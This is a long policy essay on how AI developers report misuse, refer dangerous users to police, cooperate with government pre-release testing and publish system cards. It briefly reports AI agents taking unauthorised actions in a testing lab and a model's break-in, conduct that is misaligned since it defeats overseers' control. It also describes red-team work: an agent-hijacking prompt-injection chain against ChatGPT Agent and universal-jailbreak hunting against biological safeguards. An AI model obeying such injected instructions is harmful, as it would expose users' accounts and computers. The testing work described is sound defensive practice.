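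OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers may use different models at different stages of their work, and each developer sees only its own part. The companies could at least publish the date of the first known abuse beside the date of the ban, as Anthropic roughly did for GTG-1002. Readers could then calculate the discovery lag for the cases the companies caught.

The choice of countries also invites suspicion, because an American developer can report threats from these countries while pleasing its own government. All five groups in the first report came from states that the United States regards as adversaries. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) presented the work partly as a way to stop authoritarian governments from using the company's tools.

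Anthropic's 2026 report described nine influence operations, which came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. Anthropic traced one of them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that had set up about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles, changing political sides to suit its customers. None of the nine came from the United States, although the agency's audiences included Americans. Readers can't tell from the report whether American operators abused Claude less, or whether Anthropic caught fewer of them or chose to report fewer.

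Critics also suspected advertising. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, rated the GTG-1002 report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic did use the report to argue that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence, and Graham used the hearing to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. But the company also admitted that spies had got past its safeguards, and a congressman asked its witness why it had taken two weeks to notice. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its more reassuring message that its models gave hackers little they did not already have. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, but not to assume that the attacks were invented.

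### What governments heard before publication

Most of the private notices behind the reports have not been published. Anthropic says that in every hacking case in its 2026 report it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It gives slightly more detail on ShinyHunters, saying that it engaged government authorities, companies and victims, but it does not name the authorities or say when it contacted them.

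This matters most when the victim is a government. The hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. Another group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. In its accounts of these thefts, Anthropic does not say whether it told either government. A phrase like "authorities and industry partners" would be accurate even if it had told only the FBI. Anthropic may well have told both governments, and it may have left out the countries' names to protect them.

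"Where appropriate" can also be a sensible condition. One operator in the 2026 report prepared fake grassroots posts supporting Kenya's government before the 2027 election. A notice to the Kenyan authorities might have gone to people who stood to benefit from the campaign. In a Southeast Asian scam network that OpenAI described, some users' conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape, which suggests that some of them were trafficking victims. OpenAI said that it could not determine any individual's circumstances. The local police might have been able to, but before contacting them the company would need to be sure that they would treat those people as victims.

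The order of events is clearest for GTG-1002, because Anthropic says it dealt with authorities during its ten-day response, well before it published. The claim comes from the company alone, and neither its report nor Graham's testimony names an agency. In the 2026 cases, Anthropic disrupted the earliest activity in December 2025 and published on 10 September, so a government that received no private notice and relied on the report could have waited about nine months. For each case, the companies could say when they first gave notice and what type of body received it, such as a police force or the victim's own government. They could usually do so without naming a victim or exposing an investigation.

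## Reports to police about dangerous users

Developers have less time to report a customer who seems about to hurt someone than a propaganda network, which they can study for months before publishing anything. The police also need the customer's name, which a public report would leave out. US law requires developers to report child sexual abuse material they find on their services, but so far developers have decided for themselves whether to call the police when a user writes about shooting people. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to report one such user, who killed eight people in British Columbia eight months later.

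### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the remote town of Tumbler Ridge (population about 2,400), for conversations about gun violence. The system passed the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

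About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard. People suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has tested that claim.

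OpenAI's test for a referral was whether a case involved "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said it had found no credible or imminent planning. It was arguably right that the risk was not imminent, since the attack was still eight months away. But requiring imminence is a weakness in the test, because it excludes people who are still preparing.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms, along with homemade explosives, methods of suicide and fictional mass shootings. In September she uploaded a photo of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and the chatbot called it "super cute". OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who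 return, but it failed to detect her. The ban did little to stop her, and the police did not know to watch her.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

### What OpenAI told officials after the shooting

OpenAI met a representative of the British Columbia government the next day. The two sides had arranged the meeting beforehand, according to TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*. The Post Millennial, relaying the Globe and Mail, reports that it was about a possible satellite office in Canada. OpenAI did not mention the account. On 12 February it asked the province how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and the province's director of policing put them in touch. The premier's office said OpenAI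 had not told anyone in government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for saying nothing on 11 February. It found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and the staff discussing office space may not have known about either account. The request on 12 February is harder to explain that way, because by then someone at the company had a reason to contact the police.

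The public learned of the ban from the Wall Street Journal, eleven days after the shooting by Mother Jones' count. The RCMP then confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The federal government summoned the company's safety officials, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026), and four ministers met OpenAI on 24 February.

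Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She disclosed the second account and promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automatic flags. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago" and would refer the June account if it discovered that account today.

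"Several months ago" was before the shooting. For at least part of the time between the ban and the attack, OpenAI had criteria under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but it had already closed her case. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Reviewing them all might have been a large job, but there were presumably few cases that a dozen employees had argued over.

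Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Premier David Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

### The looser threshold

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published four days after the apology, explains how a conversation can now lead to a referral. Automated systems flag the conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation that scores the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company still calls the police only for an "imminent and credible" risk, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time. Staff now apply the phrase differently, but outsiders can't check how because OpenAI has not published the structured criteria.

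On 30 October OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI did not name the countries, say how many referrals led to arrests or give a figure for any earlier quarter (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals.

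OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If his detention began with his arrest, the police arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter started, so the referral was not one of that quarter's 200.

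Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. The company discloses it in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, governments sent it ten emergency requests, and it disclosed data in one case. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But police have to suspect someone before they can ask, and nobody had told the RCMP about the banned account.

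The main American parallel is the deadly shooting at Florida State University. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of facilitating it and wants heavy fines for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. That accusation is mainly about what the chatbot did, whereas the Canadian case is also about what employees knew and did not share outside the company.

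### Lawsuits and the sealed chats

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, seeking the cost of a new school, among other things. The suit makes eight claims under California law, and no court has ever applied the central one, a duty to warn the police, to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The plaintiffs say one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy" (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

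A call to police could have prevented the attack, but it might also have changed nothing. Police had already dealt with the family over mental health and firearms, according to Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI*. They would have had reason to take a referral seriously, but their earlier visits had not prevented the attack. The RCMP's criminal investigation and a planned coroner's inquest may show what officers would have done with the information.

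In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. It argues it had no duty to warn anyone and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case requiring psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it doesn't fully address the reason for the comparison, which is that a therapist may be the only person who hears the threat. OpenAI could emphasize the difference in scale more, since a therapist knows each patient and a chatbot company knows hardly any of its users.

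OpenAI gave the chats to the RCMP but refused to show them to the province of British Columbia. The province's privacy commissioner asked in February for information about the chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June after OpenAI failed to comply, and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026), and its lawyers in California are trying to keep thousands of messages sealed. Journalists published some of the chats in September, and the federal government said their report raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

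The province has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. This would punish a company for its part in a crime, which is different from requiring it to report a dangerous user.

### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code gives online providers much less discretion. Whether or not the harm is imminent, a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the national CyberTipline. The report may include the material itself and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews it and sends it to law enforcement. The statute does not require providers to search for such material, so the number of reports depends partly on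 how thoroughly a company searches.

The first row of OpenAI's counts comes from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the others from OpenAI.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

OpenAI's reports rose 79-fold in the first year and by another 69% in the second. Abuse may not have grown that fast, because OpenAI seems to have changed how it files reports. An average report contained more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one a year later. The number of pieces of content reported rose 23-fold in the first year. OpenAI also says that it may send several reports about one user or one image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. Other large AI companies such as Google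 publish totals but don't say what share relates to AI, according to Ars Technica, so their figures can't be compared with OpenAI's.

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent NCMEC about 700 reports a day. In the following quarter it made 200-odd referrals about violence, or roughly two a day. The legal duty explains part of this gap, and the nature of the evidence explains another part. An abusive image is itself illegal and a trained reviewer can usually recognise one, but a reviewer of violent messages has to predict what a stranger will do. NCMEC also sorts reports before the police see them, whereas OpenAI sends its referrals about violence directly to law enforcement.

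### Why a low threshold worries people

When OpenAI described in 2025 how it reports users to the police, many people were angry that it did so at all. Futurism asked how the company would stop "swatters" from posing as someone else and typing violent threats to get that person's home raided. Futurism's readers feared that armed officers would make a mental-health crisis worse. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that too many referrals could cause a young person "distress" if officers arrived unannounced.

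Privacy matters even to users whom the police never contact, because people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect its developer to report them. For that reason, OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer users who threatened only themselves, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Van Rootselaar wrote about both suicide and violence, so distinguishing between the two does not always determine whether to refer a user.

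False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate system, because so few users are dangerous. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them, one in a million, are planning an attack. Its automated detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 450 planners and roughly 500,000 harmless people, so only about 0.09% of its flags are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the proportion of planners among users, *s* the share of planners the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users it flags.

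Human review greatly reduces referrals of harmless users. In the table, strict reviewers refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users. Lenient reviewers refer 98% of the planners and 5% of the harmless users.

| Invented example | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 450 | 500,000 | 0.09% |
| Strict review | 405 | 5,000 | 7.5% |
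| Lenient review | 441 | 25,000 | 1.7% |

Even the strict reviewers report about twelve harmless people to the police for every planner. The lenient reviewers report 36 more planners but also 20,000 more harmless people, or about 556 for each additional planner.

### The case for reporting more

The example is a strong argument against sending every automatic flag to the police, but a much weaker one against referring the few accounts that worry experienced staff, as Van Rootselaar's did. OpenAI still made only about two referrals a day worldwide after loosening its criteria.

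A similar dispute came up in Britain in November, at the public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* quotes YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, who said it would be impractical to report every hateful comment and video that the company removes. The inquiry's barrister, Nicholas Moss, asked whether he was seriously suggesting that the police would not want such reports. Rawle was probably right that reporting every comment would be impractical, but a company could still report the worst ones.

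Better detection can also reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. In November, OpenAI released a new classifier for child-abuse images that it developed with NCMEC. In early tests, it flagged 48% fewer images and found as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Violent intent will be harder to classify than an image, but a similar improvement would help.

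OpenAI's staff had already read Van Rootselaar's messages. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the company also had her name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. Referring her to the police would have intruded further on her privacy, but they could have compared the messages with what they knew about the family and its guns, which OpenAI could not do.

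How far the threshold for referrals should fall depends largely on how often referrals are wrong and what the police do to the people referred. OpenAI has not published information on either. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

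## Testing by government institutes before release

A developer that reports a user to the police decides what the report contains. Testing before release gives a government more independence, because its own experts examine the model. But the developer still decides whether to hand over the model and in what condition.

### What a developer hands over

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an institute that receives it early may test a weaker version than the finished product. Receiving it late leaves little time for testing. US officials seem to prefer later access. Axios reports that in August 2026 they encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no minimum, so a developer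 could offer a week.

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing with them off shows what it could do for someone who had defeated them. Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The order also provides for rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Axios reports that the government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A finding can therefore reach national-security officials without appearing in any public report.

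The institutes have no formal power to delay a release, and Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates". But governments can apply pressure in other ways. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. The possibility of such restrictions gives developers a reason to cooperate with tests that are formally voluntary.

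### Early promises and the first joint tests

Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give UK AISI access to their latest models ahead of release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Within six months of the summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute this access. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of that report, only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without allowing time for British testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

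Politico may have missed some tests, because developers and the institute don't normally discuss unreleased models publicly. But the AI Security Institute's first published results are consistent with the complaint, because they came from tests in April 2024 of models that were already public. Its *Fourth progress report* announced these results before the Seoul summit in May.

Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let the institute test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, as the two had agreed that April in the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the access was probably as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would have advertised anything better. The post contrasted this with DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn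 its safety features down or off. Anthropic's silence suggests the access was shallow but doesn't prove it. The worry about shallow access is sound, because users have far longer than an institute to find out what a model can do, and they may later have better techniques.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that by November 2024 the UK institute had tested 16 models in a year, also without a statutory basis.

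The US and UK AI Safety Institutes first published results together for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate but complementary tests of its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published the results on 19 November. The governments could therefore learn about the model before its release, but the public didn't see the results until four weeks after it. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in the results on both biology and safeguards.

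The institutes next tested OpenAI's o1 model, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. OpenAI left the institutes' results out of its system card, so readers had to find them in the institutes' own report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), which included a section on the limits of the results.

### How CAISI took over ChatGPT Agent

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the Trump administration later turned the American one into CAISI. Both continued their technical work with developers, and the best-documented test took place that summer.

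OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf, for instance to visit websites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built. In July 2025, CAISI's specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents attacked the released product, using ChatGPT Agent itself to help find its weaknesses.

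CAISI's team found two software vulnerabilities that OpenAI's other protections seemed to make harmless. OpenAI says the team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but CyberScoop says OpenAI's engineers made that mistake. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled any computer the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

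CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack worked half the time, which would have been more than enough for a criminal, who could move on to another user after a failure. Neither flaw would have looked urgent on its own, which is a good argument for inviting outsiders who think differently from the company's engineers. Despite CAISI's early access, the product went on sale with the flaws, and users were exposed to them until CAISI finished its work.

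### Testing the biological safeguards

UK AISI had much deeper access that year. From May to August 2025 it tried to get past the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public;
- "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations.

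OpenAI also switched off individual protections so that UK AISI's testers could attack one part of the system at a time, and it stopped banning their accounts. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat the safeguards across many different questions. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI changed its safeguards after each round of findings, and UK AISI then attacked the new version.

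The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In some configurations, dangerous material could pass in or out without any check. OpenAI fixed these configurations and retrained some of its classifiers. By the end of testing, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, so OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they finished.

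That conclusion assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that an attacker develops the method on OpenAI's own service. Still, this examination was far more thorough than a test of a finished chatbot.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes tested it on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and the company used the findings to strengthen the system.

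### CAISI's new agreements and an unpublished framework

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

Less than a month later, the June order gave the most sensitive decisions to other agencies. It told them to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework for sharing those models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House finished the framework by early August but had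 still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Sources told Axios that the framework excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Many companies with less advanced models seemed likely to fall outside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that the standards be checked by independent research centres that have secure facilities and existing defence contracts. This would take extra time and money but would not require publishing the classified tests.

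Meanwhile CAISI was struggling. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring CAISI more attention and money, but it could also make staff reluctant to report findings that the president or the developers would dislike.

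### From Mythos Preview to Gemini 4

UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

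Three successes out of ten is a rough measurement, with a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The rate is also very sensitive to small improvements in the model. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely aren't, a 30% chance of finishing them all would imply about a 96.3% chance of completing each one. Raising that to 98% would lift the overall success rate to 52%. A government that tested a slightly earlier version could therefore badly underestimate the released model.

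British access continued into the summer. A minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the institute access, although comparable American organisations had it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had the model. This does not fully explain the institute's lack of access, because Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations and the institute had tested that model anyway, as Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

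The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, but the 2024 reports about Claude 3 suggest it had happened before. It may have been the first time since the developers began sharing models regularly.

At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*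 (Stan, 2026).

A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The June order partly supports this account, since under it the US government would see a model before other trusted partners. In August, however, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become one of those partners. British officials had to learn from individual launches where they came in the order of access.

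The interruption may have been short. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and working with the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not name all the models. Narayan was confident about access to these models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

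### Releases with no known test

The public cannot compile a full list of untested models. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reproduces parliamentary answers. He repeated the phrase in March when asked about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

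Of the large American developers, Meta has the least public evidence of government testing before release. NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026 do not name it as a partner, and Politico reported in 2024 that it was among the companies that had not shared models with Britain. The US framework also excludes open models, which a developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded them. xAI's May 2026 agreement provides for testing but does not show that CAISI examined any particular version of Grok. Mythos 5.1 is the clearest recent case of a model that the British institute did not receive before launch, though American organisations did.

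A government institute may have tested a model without the public knowing. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it has written that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It can also buy access to a model after public release, like any other customer, but it may then lack the prototypes and helpful-only models that made the 2025 tests so productive.

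### What governments don't learn from a test

Government testers learn what a model can do and how it behaves in the conditions they set up. In August 2026, UK AISI caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. But such testing would not have told Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI did not intend to release the model involved, so a framework for testing models close to release would probably not have covered it. CAISI's work on unreleased models narrows this gap, but CAISI did not specify in its announcement how many of those models were prototypes and how many were about to launch.

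A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Even if Anthropic had briefed UK AISI fully when the institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it could not have mentioned a break-in by one of its models that month, because it did not discover the break-in until late July.

Testing a model also reveals little about the security of the company that built it. The British institute could measure Mythos Preview's hacking ability accurately and have no reason to examine how Anthropic managed its contractors, the weak point in that model's unauthorised use. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was closer to a security inspection, but it covered one product, not OpenAI's internal network.

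### The case for voluntary access and the case against

Developers volunteer for these tests partly because they benefit from them. OpenAI argues that government experts have knowledge of national security that it lacks, find problems it would otherwise miss, and achieve more through a continuing relationship than through a single test before launch. It has also urged US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The British institute says its work on safeguards is meant to inform governments and help developers strengthen their systems (AI Security Institute).

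Confidentiality makes the second purpose possible. OpenAI probably wouldn't give testers its monitors' reasoning if they might publish it, and publishing a full description of a working jailbreak would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A company forced to cooperate might also hand over only the minimum the law required. These arguments justify keeping technical details secret, but they don't explain why a government should refuse to say whether it tested a model, or why the White House could not publish its unclassified framework.

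Critics are more concerned that access can end at any time. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said of the Mythos 5.1 case that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the case a worrying precedent and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the United States also loses when Britain cannot test a model, because fewer skilled people look for its flaws.

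Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued instead that the US government increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset and may regard early foreign access to models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that depended on the UK's testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

A British testing law would solve only part of this problem. Britain could require a test before a model is sold there, which would put pressure on companies that wanted British customers. Such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, and it could force a company to choose between British law and a request from the White House. The United States could require tests of every model its companies build, but that would take new legislation, because the June order expressly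 avoids requiring them.

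## System cards that came on time, late or never

Most governments have no institute that can examine a new model before its release, and even Britain's did not get to examine Mythos 5.1 beforehand. Their officials depend on the system card, the document in which a developer describes what a model can do, how the company tested it for dangers and which safeguards it added. A full card also names the outside groups that tested the model and explains why the company thought it safe to release. A health ministry that wants to know whether a new chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen has few other sources until independent researchers have had time to study the model.

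Timing matters because people can start using a model on the day it comes out. If the system card follows a month later, officials spend that month relying on the company's advertising. Even a card published on time gives only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound because techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving.

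### Release dates and card dates

The table shows the number of days between a model's first public release and the publication of its system card. The rows for 2024 and 2025 include releases that critics singled out, so the delays are probably longer than in a random sample. Most of the 2026 rows are OpenAI's, because its releases drew the complaints under California's new law.

| Model | Release | Card | Delay in days |
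|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
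| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 8 at most |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 (safety overview) | 0 |

Millions of people were already using GPT-4o when OpenAI published its system card. The delay is easier to excuse for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, because only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it for the first 23 days. OpenAI published that card on the day it opened the feature to cheaper plans.

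OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. It told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not have one because it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 wasn't OpenAI's most capable model, but it was better at programming than GPT-4o, which did have a card.

Meta published its Llama 4 card on the day of release. Publishing on time matters more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it later. But Meta described its tests for weapons and hacking risks in a few paragraphs, without scores, so a government that read the card on time still didn't learn much from it.

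The record for 2026 looks better. OpenAI released a safety report with GPT-5.3-Codex and posted a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the day it began rolling out the model (OpenAI, 2026). That year's arguments were about what the cards contained.

### The protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro

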